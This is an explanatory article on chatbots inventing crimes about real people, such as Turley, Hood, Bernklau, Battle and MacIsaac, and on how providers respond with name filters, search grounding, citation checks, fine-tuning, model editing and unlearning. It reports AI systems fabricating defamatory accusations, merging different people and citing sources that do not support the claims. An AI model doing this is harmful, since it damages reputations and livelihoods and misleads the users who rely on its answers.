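Jonathan Turley is a law professor at George Washington University and a Fox News legal analyst. In spring 2023, he learned that ChatGPT had produced a false sexual harassment claim against him. The answer placed the incident on a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students, when he supposedly taught at Georgetown, and cited a Washington Post article.

Turley explains in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that every element of the story was false. Nobody had made such a claim, the trip never took place, he had never taught at Georgetown, and the Post had never published the article. When the Post investigated, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation.

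Turley did not sue. He assumed OpenAI would correct the problem, and says the company never contacted him. By December 2024, people who asked ChatGPT about him had been getting an error message for more than a year. He said the choice was to be "seen falsely as a felon or be unseen entirely". Because OpenAI had not told him about the block, he had no chance to ask for a narrower remedy or to say whether he wanted this one.

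Turley suggests the law might need a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, though he notes that American law has no precedent for it. Such a right would be hard to define. A newspaper doesn't have to write about a professor who wants to be in it, and a chatbot company could argue that it has the same freedom. A duty to tell people that their name is on a list of blocked names would be much simpler, and would have solved part of Turley's problem.

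Some critics saw the block as political. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly got the error when it asked ChatGPT about Turley, while ChatGPT wrote at length and favourably about Nina Jankowicz, who had led a short-lived disinformation board in the Biden administration. The group took the contrast as a sign of censorship. But two names are too few to show a political pattern, and the other people known to be blocked have no obvious politics in common. Turley himself writes that there is no reason to see "some dark corporate conspiracy".

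### The other names

On 26 November 2024 a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not produce the name David Mayer. The question spread over the following weekend, and people began trying other names. 404 Media reported that the names of Turley and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain triggered the same error, and users found several more.

| Name | What may explain the block | Latest report |
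|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | He threatened to sue over an invented conviction | Blocked in December 2024, and in a later, undated forum thread |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | He complained publicly about an invented harassment claim | Blocked on 25 April 2025 |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | He reportedly asked OpenAI to erase his data | Blocked in December 2024 |
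| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | Unknown | Blocked in December 2024 |
| David Faber, news anchor at CNBC | Unknown | Blocked in December 2024 |
| David Mayer, a name that many people share | A tool flagged it by mistake, according to OpenAI | Unblocked by 3 December 2024 |

OpenAI explained only the Mayer block. It told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and told The New York Times that the tool had done so for privacy protection. It did not say which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to protect. Many Reddit users suspected it was a member of the Rothschild banking family, but Ars Technica found no evidence for that.

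Another candidate was David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the same name as an alias, and the professor's family said the confusion caused him trouble with travel, payments and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether the error was connected to him.

The word "tool" suggests that software can add a name to the list without anyone complaining. That might explain why Zittrain's name was blocked. He says he never asked for a block and had noticed the error some time earlier without knowing the cause. Journalists also checked whether the cause was the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Zittrain and Turley, but the names of other authors cited in the lawsuit caused no error.

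Scorza's case is somewhat clearer. According to Techdirt, he posted in 2023 about using European data protection law to have OpenAI delete the data ChatGPT had on him. The blog infers that OpenAI responded to his request by blocking his name. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI has told a regulator that it could block false output about a person but not correct it. Techdirt can only guess that Faber made a similar request.

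Benj Edwards of Ars Technica argues that the filter began with Hood, so the other names probably came from complaints too. When Techdirt called this speculation, Edwards answered that OpenAI knew of the reporting and had not disputed it. But OpenAI refuses to discuss individual cases, so it would not dispute a wrong explanation either. The explanation also does not account for Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI over an invented accusation. ChatGPT had no difficulty with his name in Edwards' own test. Complaints are a good explanation for Hood, Turley and Scorza, but there is little evidence that they explain the other names.

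It is unclear whether OpenAI still blocks any of these names at the end of 2026. The latest dated test seems to be the one of Turley's name in April 2025. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, but replacing a model does not remove a list kept outside it. In its current removal policy, OpenAI asks applicants to specify whether they want to remove a name, email address, phone number or web address, so that its staff can find the item quickly. This would suit a filter that matches text, but the policy does not describe how OpenAI carries out a request.

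### Products without the filter

A name block protects a person only in the products where the provider installs it. OpenAI's block covered ChatGPT but not the API, so chatbots that other companies built on the API could still show the model's accusations to customers, who might not know that the answers came from an OpenAI model. These chatbots could matter more to an accused person than ChatGPT if, for instance, a recruitment firm used one to research applicants.

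A filter in ChatGPT also does not cover other companies' products that use the same model. Microsoft's Bing, for example, repeated the accusation against Turley because it ran on a model from OpenAI. A person in Turley's position would have to find every such product and complain to each company separately.

Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's claims that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He alleged that Meta removed his name from the chatbot's written answers while its voice feature kept repeating the accusation. The parties settled that August, before a court had examined the evidence, so the allegation remains unproven. It is technically plausible because a company can use the same model in separate text and voice products, and a filter added to one would not automatically cover the other.

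### Reliable protection, at the public's expense

A block protects the accused person well within the product that uses it. With an ordinary correction, even after 300 harmless answers in a row, the model might still make the accusation in one answer out of a hundred. A filter that matches letters does not depend on the model's random choices, so a few tests with the listed name are enough to show that it works. Adding a name takes little work, and the protection can start the same day. It also continues when the company changes models, provided the company keeps the filter. However, people can evade such filters or abuse them to interrupt other users' work.

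Blocking a name also blocks all accurate information about the person. Users could not get information from ChatGPT about Hood's part in exposing the scandal, or about Turley's books and congressional testimony. They also could not use it for tasks in which a blocked name was incidental. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Hundreds or even thousands of people may share that name, and the block affected all of them, though at most one could have had a reason to want it.

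A complete block is hard to justify for someone like Hood under OpenAI's current standards. When the company reviews a removal request, it considers the person's role in public life and whether the information helps people judge how someone has carried out a public role. It also treats information about public or professional activities as more likely to remain relevant. A name filter can't make these distinctions, so it removes information about Hood's real whistleblowing along with the invented prison sentence.

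The unexplained error can harm the person too. Users who saw ChatGPT fail when it tried to write a name wondered what the person was hiding, or who had the power to hide it. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on one conspiracy forum. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports concerns about a "Streisand effect", where trying to hide information draws attention to it. Providers could improve the message by telling users that the product does not answer questions about some people for privacy reasons, and that this implies nothing about their conduct. This change would take almost no effort and would still give users no information about the accusation.

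### A stopgap that can last for years

The best argument for a block is that other repairs take time. Suppose 200 people a week ask a chatbot about a woman, and 5% of the answers falsely accuse her of fraud. If the provider needs eight weeks to find and test a proper correction, the chatbot will accuse her about 80 times in the meantime. A block prevents those accusations, but it also stops about 1,520 answers that would not have accused her.

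Whether blocking a person's name does more good than harm depends mostly on who she is. If she is a private person with an unusual name, the lost answers were probably of little use, and many may have contained other invented details. If she is a mayor in the middle of an election campaign, voters lose valuable information about her. A common name adds to the harm, because the block also affects everyone else who has it.

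The argument also assumes that the block ends. Hood's was in place for at least about a year and a half, and Turley's for well over a year. OpenAI lifted the Mayer block within days of the publicity, so it can unblock a name quickly when it wants to. An expiry date would oblige the company to check periodically whether its current model still makes the accusation. OpenAI could do this easily, because the model is available without the filter through its API.

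Techdirt argues that these blocks reward people for making legal threats. Hard-coding a name may be the cheapest way to get rid of a complaint, but the blog considers it neither sustainable nor sensible, and says it amounts to removing "the loud threatening complainers". That description only partly fits the known list, because Turley and Zittrain made no legal threat, and Walters sued but is not on it.

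The argument is stronger as a warning about incentives. A lawyer's letter can cost a provider a lot of money, while a block costs almost nothing, so people who can afford lawyers are more likely to get their names blocked. The provider has the same incentive when someone with a real conviction calls an accurate answer defamatory. OpenAI offers some protection against this by weighing the public interest and asking for evidence when it reviews requests. But the company says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, and a busy reviewer may find it easier to grant a block than to work out who is right.

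Techdirt proposes holding users responsible when they publish a chatbot's claims, or otherwise act on them, without checking them first. That would work reasonably well against a journalist who prints an invented crime, but it would be much harder to enforce against an employer who believes the accusation and turns down the applicant, because the applicant may never find out why.

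## Answering from search results instead of from memory

A name block hides everything about a person, true or false. Providers can instead try to remove only the false accusation through retrieval grounding, in which the model answers from documents that the software has just fetched. Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot work this way, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do too whenever they search the web.

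### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot whether a job applicant, a surveyor in Leeds, has ever been in trouble. An AI Overview appears only alongside a search, but most chatbots search only if the model generates a search request instead of an answer. The model also rewrites the question, so "Has she ever been in trouble?" may become her name followed by "surveyor Leeds fraud". A query that names a crime tends to return pages about crime.

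The search engine compares this query with pages it has already collected. It ranks them partly by shared words and partly by similarity of meaning, which it measures by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Neither method shows which person a page is about. If another surveyor with the same name went to prison for fraud, the report of that trial may match the query better than the applicant's own website.

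Whole pages are usually too long to use, so the software cuts them into passages and keeps the few that fit the query best. Cutting can remove details that distinguish two people, because news articles tend to give a defendant's full name, age and town once, near the top, and use only the surname after that.

The software then gives the model the selected passages, the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model still predicts one token at a time, with the same weights as before, but the passages change the probabilities. If one of them gives 2011 as the year the surveyor qualified, "2011" becomes far more likely than any other year. However, the model can still copy a passage inaccurately or combine facts from two passages in one sentence.

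Finally, the product adds citations. In some products, the model generates them as it writes, the same way it generates words. In others, a separate program looks for a page that resembles each finished sentence. Either way, the link shows that a page seemed relevant, but not that it supports the sentence.

### What documents fix, and what stays in the weights

Retrieval works best against accusations that are entirely made up, because a single page from a professional register gives the model real facts about the surveyor to write from. If the search finds nothing, the model can say so, although the incentive to guess remains. ChatGPT apparently stopped accusing Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murder once it began searching the web for information about people.

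Corrections also reach users faster, because when a newspaper amends an article, a grounded product can use the new wording as soon as the search engine has collected the page again. The public can still get accurate information about the person, with links for checking it.

Answering from search results leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the accusation can come back when the user turns search off, when the search fails, or when the model answers without searching. Another company may also run the same model without search. Suppose a chatbot runs a search for 98% of questions about a man, and accuses him in 5% of the answers it gives without one. Out of 10,000 questions, it would answer 200 without searching, and about ten of those answers would contain the accusation. To check whether a fix worked, an accused person should therefore test the product with search off as well as on.

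The old association can probably also affect how the model reads a document. If a passage is ambiguous about who "the accused" is, a model whose weights already link a person's name with crime may misread the phrase as referring to that person.

### A court reporter with other people's convictions

Martin Bernklau reported on criminal trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on the widowed. These were all people who had been defendants in cases he covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

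Copilot also supplied the journalist's address, his telephone number and a route to his home, according to Futurism, which cites the public broadcaster SWR, where the story first appeared. Copilot's ability to find these accurate details made the false claims about him more dangerous, since a model answering from memory would rarely know where an obscure journalist lives.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* lists the chatbot's bizarre citations, which included videos of the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem. Only the fourth linked video came from Bernklau. Those links could hardly have supplied the accusations, so the model may have relied mainly on its weights, which associate Bernklau's name with many words about crime. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's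 full name, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name in the article, which would make this error easier.

The Decoder, citing SWR, reports that Microsoft tried to remove the false entries, but they reappeared after a few days. It is unclear exactly what the company removed. If it suppressed particular answers or pages, the entries could be expected to return, because the model could write the same thing again from other material. heise online points out that lawyers and judges run the same risk.

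### Two men named Battle

Jeffery Battle is an American aviation lecturer and Air Force veteran who promotes himself as the Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, tried to join the Taliban after the September 11 attacks and went to prison. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing described the two men as one person in a paragraph above its search results for the professor's name.

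Browning (2026), in a law review article on libel by chatbots, reproduces the paragraph, which opens with the professor's company, military service and degrees. The next sentence begins "However, Battle" and describes the other man's eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy. Nearly every detail was true of one man or the other, but the paragraph falsely implied that they were the same person, which Browning calls "libel by juxtaposition".

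In *Large Libel Models*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, Eugene Volokh observes that someone using ordinary search might have seen separate stories about a Jeffrey and a Jeffery and realized that these were two people. A summary that merges the stories into one paragraph removes that clue, so the reader has no particular reason to suspect that it describes two people.

Battle used Bing's form for reporting a concern, received a case number and exchanged emails with the Bing team. The results disappeared at times but returned under different web addresses. By early June 2023, he said, Microsoft was sending him only generic acknowledgements. A lawyer wrote to the company on 23 June. Battle sued on 7 July, representing himself and asking for $25 million. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* notes that he also wanted a remedy that would permanently keep the false information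 out of Bing.

In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland based its decision on a Microsoft account that Battle had opened in December 2003, and never considered whether the paragraph was defamatory. Microsoft's terms require American account holders to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury. The terms define "dispute" to be "as broad as it can be" and cover claims about both Bing and Copilot.

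Microsoft's records showed that Battle had clicked to accept updated terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued. He objected that the company had introduced new arbitration terms once the case was under way, but the August 2022 version already contained essentially the same clause, and Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby found that he had accepted both versions. On 23 October 2024 she ordered arbitration, paused the lawsuit and denied his request for an injunction as moot. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the law firm Haynes Boone, found in 2026 that the court's docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

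Battle's account had little to do with the injury. Strangers searching for him would have read the same paragraph if he had never used a Microsoft product, but without an account he would not have agreed to arbitrate. People who open an account to see what a chatbot writes about them may be giving up their right to sue in court. The arbitration clause lets an arbitrator order a remedy for the individual, so Battle could still have had the paragraph removed, but the decision would set no precedent for other victims.

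### A cancelled concert

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax in Canada, confronted the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with a Google AI Overview that called him a sex offender, and cancelled his concert. It later apologised publicly. His statement of claim against Google, reported in Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, a Canadian Press story, alleges that the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and described him as being on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac says the information came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

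MacIsaac told the reporter that he had feared for his safety when he next went on stage. Google Canada replied in December that its summaries change frequently and that it uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve the system. MacIsaac says nobody at Google contacted him or apologized.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million and dropped the lawsuit on 29 July. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice gave no reason and that neither side answered questions. He may have withdrawn because of a settlement, the cost of suing or something else. No court tested his claims, but the cancellation and the First Nation's apology are public facts that lend his account considerable support.

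Even if a search for MacIsaac now produces a harmless summary, that would be poor evidence that Google fixed the problem. Google says these summaries change frequently, so a false one can disappear without anyone fixing its cause.

### Lawsuits and rulings that the sources don't contain

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, which may have led to the error. Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, and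 sued Google in March 2025.

The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost contracts, one of them worth $150,000. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court.

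In Germany, an AI Overview about two publishers included a fraud warning that was about another company (UTS, 2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a similar answer appeared after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

Summaries can also misreport an accusation in the source as an established fact. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities in the form of crypto tokens. A court ruled against him on registration but held that the fraud claims rested on disputed facts. He then settled without admitting the allegations and paid a $100,000 penalty. Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and X's Grok nevertheless produced statements that a federal court had found he committed fraud, and continued to do so after he complained.

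The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts his suits against the two companies as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. According to the blog, the reference to the SEC is accurate, but the reference to a court ruling appears to be wrong. Libel suits against newspapers often concern this sort of overstatement. This is also the kind of error where blocking a name would do the most harm to the public record, because investors have good reason to read about the registration ruling and the penalty.

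### When the denial becomes a source

Publicly fighting a false accusation creates new pages that contain both the person's name and the crime. A search engine can retrieve those pages as material about the person, and the model can misread them. This is hard to avoid because a denial normally has to repeat the accusation. In the sentence "The chatbot falsely claimed that he had assaulted a student", only the word "falsely" and the reference to the chatbot protect him. If the software selects a passage from further down the page, it may give the model a detailed account of the supposed assault that includes neither.

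In the best-known example, Bing repeated ChatGPT's invented harassment claim about Jonathan Turley when The Washington Post tested it in April 2023, and cited Turley's own USA Today article about the false accusation as one of its sources. The test is good evidence that a system answering from search results can accuse someone while linking to his denial, but it doesn't show how this happened. Bing may have misread the article, or GPT-4 may have generated the claim from memory and Bing may then have attached the closest matching page.

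Contamination can also be fairly harmless. According to the AI Incident Database, the AI search engine Perplexity based an answer about Bernklau on an article by the broadcaster SWR and named Copilot as the AI system involved. Readers could at least see where the accusations came from. Still, someone who only wanted to know about Bernklau's journalism would learn that a chatbot had called him a child abuser.

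Searches may also spread a claim. Deccan Herald reports that when Wolf River's executives typed the company's name into Google, the search box suggested a legal settlement. Google bases such suggestions largely on what other people search for, so customers who read the false summary and searched for more information may have helped produce them. False suggestions are an older problem than chatbots. Browning mentions a German who won a case against Google after its autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name.

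People who publish a correction can lower the risk by giving the person's full name, birth year, profession and actual role in the events, and by putting the denial in the same sentence as the accusation. Such a page should be less misleading when excerpted than a long narrative that reaches the truth in its last paragraph.

### How often the citations hold up

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

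In a *Nature Communications* paper, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured more directly whether cited sources support medical answers. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into single statements and compares each with the page the model cites for it. When GPT-4o answered with web search, the cited sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only about 17% of answers with five statements would have none (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In fact, about half of the answers had none, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers.

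Providers have since replaced all of these models, so today's rates are probably lower. Neither study looked specifically at accusations. An unsupported statement may still be true, and checking for support can miss a mistaken identity. Bing's paragraph about Battle linked to a Wikipedia page on the other man, which a simple check could easily have accepted as support for the prison sentence.

### Repairs before the answer appears

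A provider can make the software sort passages by person before the model combines them. The program would compare spelling, middle name, birth year, place and profession, and combine two passages into one biography only if enough of these matched. Otherwise it would show two entries or ask the user which person they mean. In Battle's case, the spelling and middle name should have been enough to keep the entries separate. The method works less well when a passage contains only a surname, so the program would have to carry over the full name and other details from the top of the article.

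Newspapers have long had to take this kind of care. Browning recalls that an Arkansas paper illustrated a story about the indictment of a lawyer, Eugene Fitzhugh, with a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. The state's supreme court upheld a negligence verdict against the paper.

Providers can also check each accusation against its citation. After the model drafts an answer, a second program picks out every statement that a named person did something wrong and tests whether the cited passage supports it. The program must also check whether the passage reports a suspicion, a charge, a conviction or a chatbot's mistake, because all four put the same name near the same crime. Most of these checkers are language models, so they miss some false accusations and reject some accurate ones. If 50 of 1,000 drafted accusations are false, a checker that catches 90% of the false ones and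 wrongly rejects 5% of the accurate ones would let five false accusations through and remove about 48 accurate ones.

The two checks catch different errors. Judging from the reported facts, they would probably have had these effects:

| Case | Matching identities | Checking the accusation against its citation |
|---|---|---|
| Bernklau | Little, since the court reports really were his | Should have stopped it, as most of the cited videos were unrelated |
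| Battle | Should have stopped it | Might have missed it, as the linked page describes a convicted man named Battle |
| MacIsaac | Should have stopped it if the passage included a first name | Might have missed it if the passage gave only the surname |
| Wolf River | Might have helped if the software confused it with another company | Should have stopped it if the complaint is right about the cited pages |
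| Grybniak | None, since the documents concern him | Would have worked only by separating the SEC's allegation from the court's ruling |

A cruder option is to show no summary when a query pairs a person's name with a crime. This rule is easy to build, and it would prevent summaries in response to leading questions, such as how many victims Robby Starbuck has. But it would have missed several known cases. Bernklau typed his name and location, the paragraph about Battle appeared in a search for his name alone, and James Keene's false life sentence appeared in a search for his net worth.

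Applying the rule to the drafted answer makes more sense. If the draft accuses a named person and fails either check, the product can drop the summary and show ordinary search results. Unlike a name block, this keeps the accurate pages available. A voter who searches for Brian Hood and bribery would get a list of articles about the scandal, but would have to open one to learn that he reported it.

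## Retraining, editing or withdrawing the model

A provider can also try to change the model's weights, which name blocks and search results leave unchanged. This is easiest to picture when the model has memorized something, because engineers then have a definite target. If a chatbot recites a woman's address from its training text, for example, they can adjust the weights until it is unlikely to do so, then ask for the address again to check.

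An invented accusation may not come from a memorized fact that the provider could delete. No document connected Arve Hjalmar Holmen with a murder, so OpenAI had no such fact to remove. In Robby Starbuck's case, the supposed accusers, dates and news articles changed from one answer to the next. The provider instead has to make the model less likely to continue a sentence about the accused person, or about little-known people in general, with a crime.

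### Training a model to admit ignorance

The broadest approach is fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights through further training. Developers train the model on examples in which the right response is to decline. They commonly build these examples from the model's own mistakes. They collect checkable questions about real people, such as where a judge studied, and ask the model each one several times. They then pair each question with the correct answer if the model was mostly right, or with a reply such as "I don't have reliable information about this person" if it was mostly wrong. Fine-tuning on these pairs makes the model more likely to give such replies.

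The training examples have to match what the model already knows. If developers wrote out the correct biography of somebody the model barely recognized, the training would reward it for stating details that nothing in its weights supports, and it might then invent details about other people. A training set meant to prevent fabricated accusations also needs leading questions, such as how many victims a man has, from which the model should learn to reply that it knows of no accusation against him.

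The cautious answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Apertus 1.5 suggest that this training can work well. Unlike a name block, it also protects people who have never complained.

This fine-tuning also makes the model refuse some questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about local politicians, gets 400 wrong, and makes a false accusation in ten of those. After fine-tuning, it declines 90% of the questions it would have got wrong and 20% of those it would have got right. Wrong answers fall from 400 to 40, and false accusations fall to about one if the refusals are spread evenly, but users also lose 120 correct answers. Developers can make the model less cautious, but then some of the errors come back, as they did when Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor.

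Even if a model declines only questions about crime, a reader who asks whether a mayor has a conviction may find the reply evasive, when the true answer for nearly everybody is no.

A provider could also train the model to answer "I don't know" to every question about one complainant. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) object in *TOFU*, a test of methods for making models forget, that a model may decline to answer while its weights still contain the information. That is a serious problem for a leaked medical record, but it matters less for an invented crime, where the harm comes from the statement itself. However, this training is in effect a softer and less reliable name block.

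### Rewriting one association

Model editing changes a model's weights to try to alter one association. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), dates from 2022. A language model represents text as lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, many of which multiply the lists by large tables of weights called matrices. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains that ROME's developers traced factual associations to matrices in the early and middle layers. They treat such a matrix as a memory that turns a key, the list of numbers representing a person, into a value, the list representing what the model associates with that person.

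To change an association, ROME keeps the key and replaces the value:

W′ = W + u cᵀ, where c = C⁻¹k and u = (v − Wk) / (cᵀk)

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. The key k is the input to the matrix at the last token of the person's name, Wk is the value the model produces before the edit, and v is the value the engineers want instead. C is a matrix that summarizes the keys found in ordinary text, and including its inverse, C⁻¹, keeps changes to the values for other common keys small. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank-one" means (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025).

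ROME finds v by adjusting it step by step until the model outputs the new answer when v replaces the old value. This description comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of model.

Brian Hood's case can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose each key and each value has only two numbers, and the first number in a value favours "was convicted" while the second favours "reported the crime". Let the rows of W be (1, 1) and (0, 0), and let Hood's key, k, be (2, 1). The model then produces (3, 0), which favours "was convicted", but the engineers want (0, 3). If C is the identity matrix, which leaves the key unchanged, c equals k and u is (−3, 3) divided by 5, or (−0.6, 0.6). The edited matrix has the rows (−0.2, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.6).

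| Person | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, who reported the crime | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Another executive, who was convicted | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (0.6, 2.4) |
| A man convicted in an unrelated case | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The edit corrects Hood's role, but it also makes the model describe a guilty executive as a whistleblower, because the executive's key resembles Hood's. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and C reduces such overlaps, so the damage is usually much smaller. But people involved in the same bribery scandal may well have similar keys, since the same articles mention them.

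According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, the method edits one fact at a time and in one direction only. After an edit that links Hood's name to reporting the crime, the model could still name him when asked who went to prison in the scandal, and preventing that would take a second edit. The paper describes ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and refers readers to a successor method for making many edits at once. It also says that a successfully edited model will still guess plausible new facts that are probably false.

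ROME is therefore better suited to correcting a reversed role than an invented accusation. An engineer could replace the false statement about Hood with a true one, but the claim that Holmen "murdered two of his sons" has no natural replacement, because nothing of the kind happened. Editing in Holmen's real occupation would not stop the model from inventing a crime when somebody asks about his criminal record.

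An edit may also reveal whom it concerns. "Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs" describes how the rank-one pattern helps identify the edited layer and the edited matrix can help identify the kind of relation that changed. If a company published the weights of a model with an edit about Hood's supposed conviction, someone might be able to work out that the company had changed a fact about criminal records.

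### Gradient ascent and a gentler alternative

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. For a prompt x and a continuation y, ordinary training reduces the loss −log P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. Gradient ascent takes small steps that increase this loss:

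θ′ = θ + η∇[−log P(y|x)]

θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the weights after the step. η is the size of the step, and ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If x is "In the banknote scandal, Brian Hood" and y is "pleaded guilty to bribery", each step makes that ending less likely.

The method has no natural stopping point. The loss keeps growing without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training continues to push the weights long after the model has stopped making the accusation. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, reduces the pressure as the unwanted text becomes rarer. Its loss for one example is:

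loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)

P₀ is the probability before unlearning began, and β is a positive number that sets how soon the updates to the weights shrink. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the examples to forget. The update to the weights equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original level, then to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth.

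*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO. But *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that, on the TOFU test, methods using gradient ascent removed much of the model's general usefulness, and that replacing gradient ascent with a different loss function largely prevented this.

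Training a model to forget one person harms related knowledge because the model uses the same weights to produce many sentences. Training that makes "pleaded guilty" less likely after Hood's name also shifts the weights that represent the scandal, the company and guilty pleas in general. Other people did plead guilty in that scandal, and the model may stop saying so. Developers usually also train the model on examples of facts it should keep. This protects those facts and others like them, but nobody can list everything worth keeping.

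The model can also repeat the false claim in different words. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, discuss an earlier finding that gradient ascent and NPO suppress the exact target text while the model still generates paraphrases of it. Lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability of others, and some of those mean the same thing. A model that no longer writes that Hood "pleaded guilty to bribery" could still write that a court found he had paid bribes.

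### Invented authors and famous people

For TOFU, the test by Maini and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The researchers trained models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers knew the models had learned about them only from these pairs. They designed the test to resemble the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

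The researchers measured how closely each model matched one that had never seen the forgotten authors, and how well it still answered questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge. None of the four methods they tried was effective. Later methods did much better on the easiest version of the test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting two authors. It also reports that, on the larger versions, models trained with competing methods gave mostly nonsense answers about the forgotten authors.

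A perfect score on TOFU would not necessarily help someone facing a false accusation. It means that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on text about the person, and such a model may still guess. Holmen had no public profile, so ChatGPT may well have been close to that condition when it called him a murderer. An accused person mostly wants the model to stop making false claims, but TOFU scores methods on how well they remove true facts.

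Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested forgetting with real people instead. They chose 200 of the most famous, ranked by Wikipedia page views, because many models already know about them. Their 13,131 test items about these people include:

- 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in;
- 2,879 ordinary questions;
- 6,984 adversarial prompts, which try to draw out the forgotten facts through role play, reversed questions and other tricks.

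Another 11,379 items check related knowledge that the model should keep.

Jin and colleagues tried six methods on two open models, LLaMA3 and Phi-3. Gradient ascent and NPO were among the better ones, but the models often still reproduced seemingly forgotten facts when tested with the fill-in sentences and the adversarial prompts. The methods also damaged knowledge about related subjects. Forgetting many people at once was much harder than forgetting one, and could make the model collapse. This would be a serious obstacle for a large provider. If only 1% of the correction requests OpenAI received in 2024 concerned a false accusation, it would have had to apply unlearning for about 766 people.

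In RWKU, the model wrote about a person, and the unlearning methods used that text, rather than any original documents, as the material to forget. A provider could do the same with fabricated accusations by collecting several hundred false answers about a complainant and training the model against them. It would first have to separate the false statements from the true ones, or the model would forget both.

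### Results from 2025 and 2026

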